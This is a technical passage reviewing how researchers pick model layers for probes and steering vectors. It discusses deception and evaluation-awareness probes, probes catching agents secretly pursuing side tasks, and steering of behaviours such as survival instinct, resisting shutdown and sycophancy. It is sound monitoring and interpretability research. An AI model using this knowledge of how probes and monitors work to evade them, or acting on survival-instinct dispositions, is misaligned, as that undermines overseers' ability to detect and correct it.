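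The layer where the plateau begins also varies between tasks. According to Bajwa and Poesio, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used logistic regression probes to choose layer 22 of 80 (a depth of 0.28) for their deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B. McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes probes read layer 31 of the same model (a depth of 0.39). *From Behavior to Mechanism* reports a later plateau in a 70B model for a probe that predicts which prompts will derail the model's response. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two classes, was 0.74 at layer 20 and between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. Using layer 22 from the deception work for this task would probably have lowered balanced accuracy by about 0.1.

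Copying the relative depth from another study doesn't reliably work either. Bajwa and Poesio used McKenzie and colleagues' training data on an 8B model, and after a sweep they chose a depth of 0.63, whereas McKenzie and colleagues had used 0.39. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that larger models may represent the stakes earlier. That may be right, but the difference could also come from the two studies' different kinds of probe and different scores for choosing the layer.

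The exact layer can matter very little. McKenzie and colleagues picked layer 31 in an early experiment with an early probe design. In the sweep they later published, accuracy rises until layer 30 and then falls slowly, so layer 31 is almost as accurate as the best layer.

In all of these sweeps, choosing a layer that is too early hurts performance much more than choosing one that is too late. If a full sweep is impossible, a layer somewhat past the middle is therefore a safer guess than one well before it. However, Sadeghi and Becker's curves and McKenzie and colleagues' curve were measured on the same kind of data the probes were trained on. Two layers can separate the same examples equally well using different features, perhaps only one of which carries over to new data. If a little labelled data from the intended use is available, it helps to include it when choosing the layer and to keep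 a separate dataset for testing.

### Why the best score in a sweep is too high

Each layer's measured AUROC is its true AUROC plus some error from using a finite set of examples. Picking the layer with the highest score favours layers whose error happened to be positive, so the chosen layer's score is too high on average.

Suppose a model has 32 layers, all with a true AUROC of 0.90, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.02. (A test set with about 130 examples of each class gives an error of that size, by the approximation Sadeghi and Becker use for their intervals.) If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest of 32 lies on average 2.07 standard errors above the mean. The expected best score is therefore

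0.90 + 2.07 × 0.02 ≈ 0.94

although no layer is better than 0.90. With 80 layers the multiplier is about 2.43, and the expected best score is about 0.95.

Real errors are not independent. Every layer sees the same examples, and neighbouring layers have most of their residual stream in common. An unusually easy set of examples raises all the scores together and does nothing to separate the winner from the rest. If the errors of any two layers have correlation ρ, the expected best score becomes

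0.90 + 2.07 × 0.02 × √(1 − ρ)

This gives 0.93 for ρ = 0.5 and 0.91 for ρ = 0.9. Neighbouring layers agree more closely than distant ones, so no single ρ is exactly right. The inflation will usually be well below the independent case.

A separate test set removes the bias. The sampling error in the test score is independent of the error that helped the layer score highest on the selection data, so it averages to zero. In the example, the chosen layer scores about 0.94 on the selection data and, on average, 0.90 on the test data. This works only if the researcher tests one layer, because reporting the best of five test scores would bring the bias back.

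If the layers really differ, the chosen layer may be worse than the oracle layer because it was chosen with limited data. Its test score is still an unbiased estimate of its own performance. Kramár and colleagues measured a similar gap for random seeds, which set the starting values for training a probe. They trained each probe design from 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. This lowered the test loss by a median of only 0.003 compared with a typical seed, while the best seed on the test set was often much better. Some of that remaining gap is inflation, since the oracle seed is the best of 100 noisy test scores. Kramár and colleagues suggest that validation data more similar to the test data might narrow the rest.

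Comparing training datasets as well as layers multiplies the number of candidate probes. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained 480 probes to detect whether a model is being tested, one for each combination of six training datasets and 80 layers. For each training dataset, it kept the probe with the highest AUROC on one evaluation set, then tested the six selected probes further. Their scores on the first evaluation set are inflated because they were selected for those scores, so the later tests are more reliable.

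Noise also affects which layer scores highest. If 10 layers are equally good, which one comes out on top is close to random and could easily change with a different sample. Two papers that report layers 12 and 17 for the same concept may therefore have consistent results. When many layers score about the same, the highest score is poor evidence that the model computes the concept at that layer.

### Reading several layers at once

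A researcher can also avoid choosing. The simplest way is to train one probe per layer and average their scores. This helps to the extent that the layers make different mistakes. If each of k layers adds noise of the same variance to its score, and the noise of any two layers has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

times the variance of one layer. With six layers and ρ = 0.8 this is 0.83, a modest improvement. The other way is to join the vectors from several layers into one long vector and train a single probe on it, which can then learn how much weight each layer deserves.

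Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tried both for detecting statements that a model believes to be false. All their probes read six layers, at depths of 0.3, 0.42, 0.55, 0.67, 0.8 and 0.9. The simplest design averages six linear probes and drops any layer whose training loss is 0.6 or higher. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69, so the rule removes only layers whose probes do little better than guessing. All six layers passed in the final probes. The rule uses only training data, so it does not inflate the test score.

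One study compared an average of linear probes with two probes that read the layers jointly. One joint probe concatenates the layers' vectors at each token, and the other is a small transformer that attends across both tokens and layers. The study tested how well each design detected actions by AI agents that were secretly pursuing a second task. On most of the larger models, all the designs came within 0.05 AUROC of each other. But on Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, the joint probes scored 0.98 and the average of linear probes scored 0.89.

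Reading layers jointly may not explain that whole gap, because the joint probes differ from the averaged probes in two other ways. They read all the tokens of the last exchange rather than one, and they are far larger, with between 5 and 8 million trainable parameters for Kimi K3 against 43,000. Greater capacity alone may explain part of the gap, since an average of small neural networks, which also read one token per layer, scored 0.94.

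Two laboratories have described probes built for production, one using every layer and the other a single layer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained a linear probe on the joined activations of every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 to catch attempts to extract information about chemical, biological and similar weapons. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges written by people trying to break the safeguards, with the alarm threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the all-layer probe, and probes on fewer layers were consistently worse. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a single layer from the middle of the model. Changing how their probes combined tokens reduced the weighted test error from 6.2% for a simple linear probe to 2.6% for the design they selected.

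The Anthropic result is the most direct evidence here that extra layers help, because only the number of layers changed. It is consistent with the flat curves from single-layer sweeps, because layers with equal AUROC can still miss different attacks at a strict threshold. Kramár and colleagues' results show that a single-layer probe can be useful, but not that one layer is enough.

Probing all layers together adds little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. Overfitting is the greater risk. In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe has 4,096 weights if it reads one layer and 131,072 if it reads all 32, so with a few hundred contrastive pairs, even the single-layer probe has more weights than examples. Hollinsworth and colleagues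 had about 153,000 training examples, but for small datasets, averaging separate probes for each layer seems safer.

*Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) takes a middle course. It ranks the layers by how well each one predicts on its own, starts with the best, and adds the next only if the score improves. It breaks ties in favor of combinations that are more stable and have fewer layers. But each attempted addition could improve the score by chance, so this method needs a separate test set at least as much as a plain sweep does.

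### Control tasks

A high score may also come from a probe that has memorised its labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. Their probes predicted the part of speech of each word. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always count as a preposition. No linguistic knowledge helps here, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and remembering its label. They define

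selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Because the network did almost as well on the control, its 0.1-point advantage on the real task is very little evidence about the representation.

Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Hewitt and Liang found that probes on the first layer of ELMo, an older language model, were slightly more accurate than probes on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises words.

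*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that the probe alone is responsible for its score on a control task with random labels. The representation also contributes, because it supplies the word identities that the probe needs. A layer can therefore gain selectivity just by losing information about individual words. The paper's own probing method scored 74.5% on such a task, which would make it look unselective, but its other tests suggested the opposite. The objection seems right, and it makes selectivity a doubtful way to rank layers. Selectivity is more useful as a warning that memorisation could account for a score.

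For safety-relevant concepts, a control task of this kind works only if something, such as a scenario or a fact, recurs in both the training and the test data, so that a probe can get test examples right by memorising labels. Keeping related examples in one fold removes most of this overlap. Shuffling labels at random across examples is a simpler check, which tests whether the accuracy could be luck. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, the probe trained on the real labels beat all 200 shuffled runs at every layer from 16 onward.

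These checks can't detect a shortcut that is present throughout the dataset, such as the deceptive examples all being longer. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* therefore compared its probes with classifiers that saw only prompt length or special tokens, and with random directions at the same layer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* trained the same kind of probe on a 1B model that had never produced the responses in question. That probe reached 0.72, presumably because the prompts differ. The 70B model's plateau was 14 points higher, and only that difference could reflect something particular to the larger model.

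## Choosing a steering layer by testing

A layer sweep takes more work for steering than for probing. Researchers can fit a probe at every layer from stored activations, but to test a steering vector they have to run the model again for each layer and coefficient and then judge the output. The results are also harder to interpret, because a layer can look useless if the coefficient was too small, or so large that the text became incoherent.

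### The steering sweep

A sound sweep goes roughly as follows:

1. Divide the contrastive pairs into three sets: one for building vectors, one for choosing settings (validation) and one for the final test.
2. Compute a steering vector at every layer from the first set.
3. At each candidate layer, try several coefficients, scaled so that the push is comparable across layers.
4. Score each setting for the target behaviour and for coherence or general capability.
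5. Drop the settings that do too much damage, pick the layer and coefficient with the largest remaining effect on the validation set, and test only that setting on the third set.

Each layer needs to be tested at several coefficients, because a larger coefficient doesn't always produce a stronger effect. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested coefficients from 1 to 20 on Llama 3.1 8B, for behaviours ranging from pirate talk to deception. Typically, as the coefficient rose, the trait became stronger and then weaker, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. The same coefficient could be close to the trait's peak at one layer and far past it at another.

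Papers set different limits on acceptable damage. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) accepts a setting only if more than 28 of 32 responses pass a language model's fluency check. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) discards a setting if the model's task completion rate drops below 80%. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, count a response as a success only if it shows the target behaviour and is still readable. They report the best score over all layers and strengths they tried, so their figures are upper limits.

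It is better to apply the damage limit before comparing layers, because otherwise the selected layer might be one where every effective coefficient ruins the text. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) tests a few coefficients at each candidate layer, ignores those that produce too many invalid outputs, and scores the layer by the largest average effect among the rest. Ties go to the earlier layer and the smaller coefficient. A second stage then chooses the coefficient to use at the selected layer.

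A tiny validation set can also lead to a poor choice. In one test of reading truthfulness from Llama 2 13B, Zou and colleagues used six examples to choose the layer. That layer scored 54.2% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, while the best layer in hindsight scored 64.2%. This was a reading task, but steering effects measured on a handful of prompts are probably at least as noisy.

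### Making the push comparable across layers

The norm of the residual stream usually grows with depth, so a steering vector of fixed norm has less influence at later layers. For example, a vector with a norm of 8, added with a coefficient of 1, is 40% as large as the residual stream at an early layer where the stream's norm is 20, but only 10% as large at a late layer where the stream's norm is 80.

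Now suppose that at both layers the behaviour changes once the push reaches 20%, and the text becomes incoherent above 60%. At coefficient 1, the pushes are 40% at the early layer and 10% at the late one, so only the early layer would work. At coefficient 4, they are 160% and 40%, so only the late layer would work. The layers are equally good in this example, but a sweep at either coefficient would make one look better because the same coefficient produces a different push at each layer.

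The remedy is to measure strength relative to the stream:

η = |α| ‖v_l‖ / r_l

where ‖v_l‖ is the length of the vector and r_l is the typical norm of the residual stream at layer l. For a push of η = 0.4, the coefficient must be 1 at the early layer and 4 at the late one.

Papers differ in how they scale the steering vector to the activation norm. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) scales the direction to length 1 and multiplies it by a chosen fraction of the layer's norm. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses a fraction of each activation's own norm, so tokens with larger norms get a larger push, and tests fractions from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* uses the layer's median norm. The median is safer in principle because a few tokens with enormous activations can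 inflate the mean, but the median and mean differed by only about 1% at the layers this paper selected.

The same relative strength can have different effects in different models. Google's Gemma 3 needed a smaller range of strengths than the other models in the abstention paper, which attributes this to Gemma's much larger residual norm. This is puzzling, because dividing by the norm should already have corrected for that difference. Perhaps a few huge coordinates make up most of Gemma's norm, so that adding a vector with even a modest fraction of that norm would change the other coordinates by a very large amount relative to their size.

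A researcher can also keep the natural length of the difference of means as the unit, though a coefficient of 1 may then be large relative to the residual stream at one layer and small at another. If the researcher tests a wide and fine enough range of coefficients at each layer, the choice of unit should not affect which layer works best. Scaling mainly avoids testing many settings that do nothing or make the text incoherent.

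### Layer choices in the founding papers

Panickssery and colleagues (often cited as Rimsky et al.) introduced contrastive activation addition, which adds a difference of means over many contrastive pairs. They swept every layer of Llama 2 at coefficients of −1 and +1, picked the layer with the largest effect, and then tried other coefficients there. They gave the vectors for all behaviours the same length within each layer, but kept the differences in length between layers to preserve the natural scale. They acknowledge that different layers may need different coefficients, and that using a constant one could have skewed which layer looked best.

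They also chose the layer using the same 50 questions per behaviour that they used to report its effect. The reported effects may therefore be slightly too high, for the same reason that the best score in a probe sweep may be. The peak is unlikely to be an accident, because all seven behaviours peaked at similar layers.

To make Llama 2 7B more truthful, Zou and colleagues ran each input with a truthful and an untruthful instruction and added the difference in activations, with a coefficient of 0.25, at every third layer from 8 to 29. In the 13B model they used every third layer from 10 to 37. They chose these settings by maximising the probability of truthful answers on a small set of examples that the model had written. Accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 31.0% to 47.9% in the smaller model and from 35.9% to 54.0% in the larger one. We can't tell from these results which of the layers were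 needed. For a related method that trains small add-on matrices, they used only layers 10 to 18 of the 7B model because later layers were unstable.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a similar contrast to find "persona vectors" for character traits such as sycophancy. Bas and Novak followed this method for their 50 behaviours and steered all of them at layer 15. Steering scored about as well as prompting on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9 out of 100), but much worse on imitating public figures (51.4 against 89.1). They conclude that steering can amplify a disposition but is poor at supplying knowledge. That is plausible, but because they used one layer throughout, some of the failures could be due to the choice of layer.

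### How Far Can You Steer?

*How Far Can You Steer?* reports the most careful sweep of this kind, covering four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and the seven behaviours that Panickssery and colleagues used. Each test question has two answers, one of which shows the behaviour. The score B(α, l) is the average probability that the model gives to that answer when steered at layer l with coefficient α.

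The search has two stages. The first scans every layer at coefficients of −1 and +1 and finds the layer where the gap

B(+1, l) − B(−1, l)

is largest. The second takes the nine layers centred on that one and tests coefficients from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. For each layer, it adds the largest increase from any positive coefficient to the largest decrease from any negative one, and the layer with the highest sum wins. In a 32-layer model this takes at most 136 steered settings, whereas testing all eight non-zero coefficients at every layer would take 256.

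The table shows the selected layers. The first three models have 32 layers and Qwen2.5 has 28.

| Behaviour | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 12 | 16 | 13 | 18 |
| Refusal | 13 | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Hallucination | 13 | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Accepting correction or shutdown | 13 | 14 | 13 | 18 |
| Survival instinct | 11 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 13 | 12 | 13 | 18 |
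| Coordinating with other AIs | 13 | 13 | 13 | 17 |
| Range of depths | 0.35–0.42 | 0.39–0.52 | 0.42–0.48 | 0.63–0.70 |

The selected layer depends more on the model than on the behaviour. Within a model, the selected layers are at most four apart, while the earliest layer selected for Qwen2.5 is deeper than any selected for the other three models. Differences of one or two layers between behaviours may well be noise, since the validation sets were as small as 68 questions.

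The scan used raw coefficients, so this sweep has the same weakness that Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged in theirs. The study calculates relative strength only to describe the settings after choosing them. A layer that needs a coefficient of 3 could score poorly in the first stage and be left out of the window.

A separate experiment in the same study does hold relative strength constant, applying each behaviour's vector at η = 0.20 at seven depths from 0.25 to 0.75 and measuring how much the other six behaviours changed. The average change was about 0.036 near a depth of 0.42 and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths. This is some evidence that vector size alone doesn't explain the middle peak, which Khan and colleagues' data on refusal could not establish. However, the experiment measured side effects on other behaviours rather than the intended effect, and the average pools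 all four models, three of which have their best layers around 0.42.

After fixing the layer, the study chose a coefficient for each behaviour and direction that kept the loss of capability within a limit. It measured capability as accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, three multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. A coefficient was acceptable if, on all three, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy was no lower than −1, −3 or −5 percentage points. Because the layer had to be chosen before this step, the results don't show whether another layer would have given more steering for the same loss of capability.

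The final test used new questions for both the behaviours and the benchmarks, and no second choice was allowed after a failure. Across 109 distinct settings, the average behavioural gain was 0.125 on the validation questions and 0.124 on the test questions, so selecting for the highest validation gain inflated the results very little. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, which means the gains came from the direction of the steering vectors and not merely from disturbing the model.

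Capability held up less well. There were 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction:

| Permitted loss | Combinations with a usable coefficient | Passed both final tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 |

The low pass rate at 1 point may partly reflect how small the benchmarks are. Suppose steering changes the outcome on 6% of 1,500 questions, half for the better and half for the worse. Average accuracy stays the same, but the standard error is √(0.06/1500), or about 0.6 points, so the lower end of the interval is −1.2 points and the setting fails.

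A steered model can also stay within these limits and lose more on abilities they don't measure. At the settings chosen for a 3-point loss, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by 10.2 points on average, though with only 64 problems the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of how badly the model predicts it) rose by 6.6%, and rose more at greater relative strengths. If a steered model needs to reason, the capability tests should include reasoning.

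### Multiple choice and free generation

The layer where steering changes a multiple-choice score most could be a poor choice for free generation. A two-option question tests a single token, and steering at a fairly late layer may be enough to make one answer more likely than the other. In free generation, the behaviour has to persist over what can be hundreds of tokens, each computed from the ones before, without ruining the text.

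The vectors can also differ between multiple-choice questions and free generation. *Sweep Less, Steer More* points out that the two responses in a multiple-choice pair are just the answer letters, which gives an obvious token to read, while open-ended responses have no such token. It builds separate contrastive pairs for free generation and repeats the layer sweep.

*How Far Can You Steer?* applied its chosen settings to free generation without a new sweep, with mixed results. A language model rated the responses from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour, without being told which were steered. Sycophancy changed as intended, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 with negative steering and 2.77 with positive steering. Negative steering reduced refusal from 2.62 to 2.25, but positive steering also reduced it slightly, to 2.51. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 with steering in either direction.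 In Llama 3.1, 7 of 24 responses with negative refusal steering were still unfinished at the 4,096-token limit, a failure that a multiple-choice test cannot reveal.

Panickssery and colleagues found a similar gap for refusal. At layer 13 of Llama 2 7B, their vector shifted the model's multiple-choice answers but barely changed the scores of its free responses, which were 4.60 out of 10 with a coefficient of −1 and 4.62 with +1.

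Both papers tested free generation only at layers they had already chosen with multiple-choice questions, so neither result shows that a different layer would have worked better. The problem could equally be the vector or its strength. Still, a good multiple-choice score is weak evidence that a layer suits free text. If testing every layer with generated text is impractical, a reasonable compromise is to use multiple-choice questions to pick several well-separated layers and then generate text at each of those.

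### When a layer profile fails in another model

Using the depths that the sweep chose for the Llama and Mistral models would mean steering Qwen2.5 at roughly layers 9 to 14, which is at least three layers too early.

Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested this kind of generalisation more widely, on up to 36 models from 14 families. They studied two methods meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt with a vector, so that the model gives, say, the antonym of a word without seeing any examples. A function vector is a sum of average outputs from selected attention heads, which the researcher adds to the residual stream. A task vector is a hidden state taken from a prompt with examples, which replaces the state at the same layer in a new prompt. The original papers had tested only a few models, and had reported that such vectors work across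 clusters of early and middle layers.

The researchers tried every layer and counted the combinations of model and task in which a vector recovered at least 90% of the accuracy that five worked examples give. Task vectors did so in 35% of combinations. Function vectors did so in 20% with the original settings, and in 52% after a search over the number of heads and over strengths from 0.5 to 64. These figures, too, use the best layer chosen in hindsight. That layer varied widely between models and tasks, and some models did not respond at any layer. Task vectors often worked well at their best layer but poorly on average across layers, so using a layer copied from another model could easily miss most of the effect.

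The models' profiles showed no clear relationship to their number of layers and heads, vocabulary size, context length or other architectural features, so there is no obvious way to predict which models will share a profile.

The same study tested DoLa, which adjusts the model's predictions by comparing the last layer with an earlier one. It raised one TruthfulQA score from 0.26 to 0.32 in the original Llama 7B, made no difference in Llama 3 8B, and lowered the score from 0.44 to 0.39 in Qwen 2 72B. DoLa assumes that factual knowledge emerges gradually over the layers. In the models the researchers plotted, the probabilities of right and wrong answers began to rise at the same layer, so comparing the last layer with an earlier one did little to distinguish them.

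These failure rates may not carry over to contrastive activation addition or to behaviors like sycophancy, because they come from other methods tested on completing word pairs. The jump from 20% to 52% also suggests that some apparent failures came from a poor choice of strength or heads rather than an unresponsive model. Still, these results and the Qwen2.5 result both suggest running a new sweep for each model and using another model's best layer as a starting guess at most.

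### Does the layer matter, or the vector?

When steering fails at a layer, it may be that no vector would work there, or that a vector other than the difference of means would. An ordinary sweep can't distinguish between these explanations, because it changes the vector along with the layer.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) froze the model and used reinforcement learning to train a separate steering vector for each layer that improves the model's answers to maths problems. Training can adjust each vector's length as well as its direction, which largely removes the need to calibrate steering strength.

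In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, steering at most single layers improved accuracy. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was 14.3% without steering and 42.9% with trained vectors at all layers. Single vectors at layers 14, 16 and 25 each reached about 40%, although layer 25 is far from the other two in this 28-layer model. These scores are for sampled answers. When the model always chose its most likely next token, many single-layer vectors matched steering at all layers.

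Vectors at different layers can also score similarly but work in different ways. The last-layer vector worked mostly by making the model begin its answer with "To", and adding that word to the prompt instead produced about three quarters of the gain. The vector one layer earlier worked partly through the last block's MLP and favoured words about procedure, such as "calculations" over "solution".

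This suggests that the narrow peaks in ordinary sweeps partly result from how researchers build the vectors. The comparison is loose, because a better opening word alone can raise a maths score, and honesty or refusal may have no such shortcut. A cleaner test would compare trained and difference-of-means vectors for the same behaviour at every layer.

The model still affects which layer works best. Sinii and colleagues found that even trained vectors gave the largest gains in the middle layers of both models they studied, and very little gain in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen, vectors at layers 23 and 24 did much worse than those at neighbouring layers. The researchers traced this to the normalisation at the start of layer 25. A vector added just before it gave 21.1%, compared with 35.2% for one trained for the point just after it. The late drop in Panickssery and colleagues' transfer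 test also suggests that the model affects which layers work.

Ye and colleagues tested how much steering success depends on the vector. They kept the same search over layers and strengths and changed only the text and token positions used to build the vector. Steering succeeded 47.6% of the time, averaged over three models, with vectors from the last token of a prompt that asks for the behaviour. Vectors averaged over text that already displays the behaviour succeeded 19.8% of the time, even at their best layers. If every layer in a sweep fails, the vector may therefore be poor, and it is worth rebuilding it from different token positions before concluding that the model can't be steered.

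## Whether the best layer for a probe is the best layer for steering

To avoid testing steering at every layer, many researchers steer at the layer where a probe is most accurate, or use probe accuracy to decide which layers to try. This works only if the layer where a concept is easiest to read is also one where changing the concept's representation affects the output.

The shortcut of steering where probes are most accurate goes back at least to *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), which aimed to make models answer more truthfully. Li and colleagues worked with attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention block, rather than whole layers. They trained one logistic regression probe per head, ranked the heads by validation accuracy, and steered only the top K. Truthfulness on TruthfulQA rose from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA trained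 to follow instructions. This result alone doesn't show that highly ranked heads are better targets than random ones. Li and colleagues also used the probes only to choose where to steer. When they compared directions to add, the difference of means worked much better than the probes' weights.

Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, use probe accuracy to filter layers instead of ranking them. They treat each layer's difference-of-means vector as a classifier and steer only at layers where its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is above 0.7. Steering got worse when they raised the cut-off past about 0.8 in Gemma-2-2B, which they attribute to intervening too rarely. The layers excluded by the higher cut-off were probably contributing to the effect, even though they classified less well than the layers that remained.

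The best layer for a probe may not be the best layer for steering. A probe can detect information that the model has not started to use, as in the early layers of Gemma-2-2B that Billa studied, or no longer uses, as with Rajaram and colleagues' image tokens.

### Three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B

Bajwa and Poesio chose separate layers for probing and steering. They probed one layer but steered a block of five, because several neighbouring layers each had some effect.

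| Behaviour | Best probe layer | AUROC at that layer | Best steering block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 1.000 | 11–15 |
| High stakes | 20 | 0.949 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 0.940 | 6–10 |

For deception, the best probe layer is inside the steering block. For high stakes, it is ten layers after the block ends, and for sycophancy, it is nine layers after.

Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the best probe layer comes later when the label is harder to work out. In the deception data, a single instruction separates the classes, and the probe reads a median of six tokens. The high-stakes prompts each describe a whole situation and have a median length of 58 tokens. In the sycophancy data, 29% of the non-sycophantic replies agree with a user who is right, so the probe has to account for both the reply's stance and whether the user's claim is true. The explanation is plausible, but three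 behaviours are too few to test it.

They chose the steering blocks by how the model judged a dialogue, and the model wrote no text of its own in this test. It saw two worked examples, then a dialogue without the behaviour, then a question such as whether the assistant had been deceptive. They added the vector only to the tokens of the dialogue and recorded

D = P(YES) − P(NO)

for the next token. Let D⁻ be the average for dialogues without the behaviour, D⁺ the average for dialogues with it, and D* the average for steered dialogues without it. The *normalised indirect effect* is

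NIE = (D* − D⁻) / (D⁺ − D⁻)

Suppose D averages −0.6 for honest dialogues and −0.2 for deceptive ones. If steering raises the average for honest dialogues to −0.4, the NIE is 0.5, because that is halfway to the deceptive average.

In a separate test, Bajwa and Poesio steered the model at every token while it wrote its own replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the replies from 1 to 10 for the behaviour and for coherence. The table gives results for the difference-of-means direction, averaged over 24 replies. The arrows run from unsteered to steered.

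| Test data | Coefficient | NIE | Behaviour score | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, same source as training | +2 | 1.57 | 4.08 → 7.54 | 4.17 → 3.42 |
| High stakes, real conversations | +2 | 1.34 | 1.67 → 2.38 | 6.21 → 3.92 |
| Deception, Roleplaying | +2 | 0.35 | 6.71 → 6.71 | 6.25 → 4.12 |
| Deception, AI Liar | +2 | 0.05 | 2.12 → 2.92 | 5.08 → 7.04 |
| Sycophancy, same source as training | +1 | −0.53 | 1.08 → 9.71 | 8.58 → 2.88 |
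| Sycophancy, maths | +1 | −0.92 | 1.04 → 9.42 | 8.17 → 4.17 |

On real conversations, steering moved the model's judgement of the stakes by more than the gap between the classes, but its replies barely changed. Bajwa and Poesio's explanation is that NIE measures how the model perceives a dialogue, while the behaviour score measures what it does. A vector could make someone else's words look deceptive to the model without making the model more likely to deceive.

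The NIE can also make a small shift look large. In the first row's data, it ranged from −4.30 at a coefficient of −2 to 1.57 at +2, so D changed by 5.87 times the gap. D can only vary between −1 and 1, so the gap was at most 2/5.87, or 0.34. If YES and NO share all the probability, an NIE of 1 means the probability of YES changed by at most 17 percentage points. On Roleplaying, the behaviour also had less room to increase, because the scenarios give the model a reason to lie and its unsteered replies already scored 6.71.

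The result for sycophancy was the opposite. At +1 the model became less likely to call the dialogue sycophantic, while its own replies scored as extremely sycophantic. I don't give this much weight because the effect was absent at +0.5 and +2, and the text was close to incoherent at +1.

The main weakness of this result for choosing a layer is that it shows which blocks are best for changing the model's judgement. Bajwa and Poesio did not compare blocks by their effect on generated replies, so steering at layer 19 or 20 might have changed the replies more. The test may also favour early layers, because Bajwa and Poesio steered the dialogue and read the answer at a later position. The change therefore had to travel between tokens, and Csordás and colleagues found that this happens mostly in the first half of the network. A vector added to the dialogue at layer 20 of 32 could come too late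 to affect the answer, even if layer 20 were a good place to steer the reply itself.

The results also depend on how the direction is computed. For deception and high stakes, logistic regression detected the behaviour best on new kinds of data, but the difference of means had the larger NIE. For sycophancy, a difference of means taken at the last token detected best, and a logistic regression direction that had learned which tokens to weight steered best. Bajwa and Poesio think the sycophancy data may explain part of this, because the replies follow a template and differ mostly in the final word, so averaging over the whole reply dilutes the difference. They never steered with the last-token direction, which might have done better. They also chose layers using only the difference of means, and a different direction could have different best layers.

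### Emotion in three multimodal models

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested whether the best layer for a probe is also the best for steering in three models that accept text, audio and images. They built a vector for each emotion from the mean difference between emotional and neutral examples, after removing the two directions along which the activations varied most. At each layer they tested, they scaled the vector to a fixed fraction of the activation's length, usually 12%, and added it. They then used a separate classifier to measure how much more of the emotion appeared in the generated text. Because of this scaling, the growth of the residual stream is unlikely to explain the differences between layers.

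The table gives depth as the layer's index divided by the last layer's index. The correlation is between probe accuracy and steering effect across layers.

| Model | Best probe layer (depth) | Best steering layer (depth) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 0.36 |

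The best probe layers are spread over most of the network, while the best steering layers lie between 0.48 and 0.74 of its depth. Wang and colleagues call the steering range an architectural invariant, but three models are too few to support that conclusion. The range also covers about a quarter of the network, or seven to nine layers, so finding the best steering layer still takes a lot of searching.

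The criterion for a dissociation, set in advance, was either a correlation below 0.30 or peaks at least five layers apart. In all three models, the peaks were at least five layers apart, but the correlation was at least 0.30. Probe accuracy was therefore a poor guide to the single best steering layer but still gave some indication of which layers steer well.

The probes in this study are also unusual. For Qwen2.5-Omni, Wang and colleagues trained probes on emotion in audio or images, tested them on text, and chose the layer with the highest average accuracy. At that layer, the model's representation of emotion in a voice or picture is most similar to its representation of emotion in text. Someone using the shortcut to steer text would normally train the probe on text too, and that probe may be most accurate at a different layer.

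#### The 26-fold figure

Wang and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-Omni towards joy on 30 prompts and report that steering in the right region was about 26 times as strong as steering at the best probe layer.

| Layers steered | Increase in joy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | 0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 |
| 18 | 0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 |
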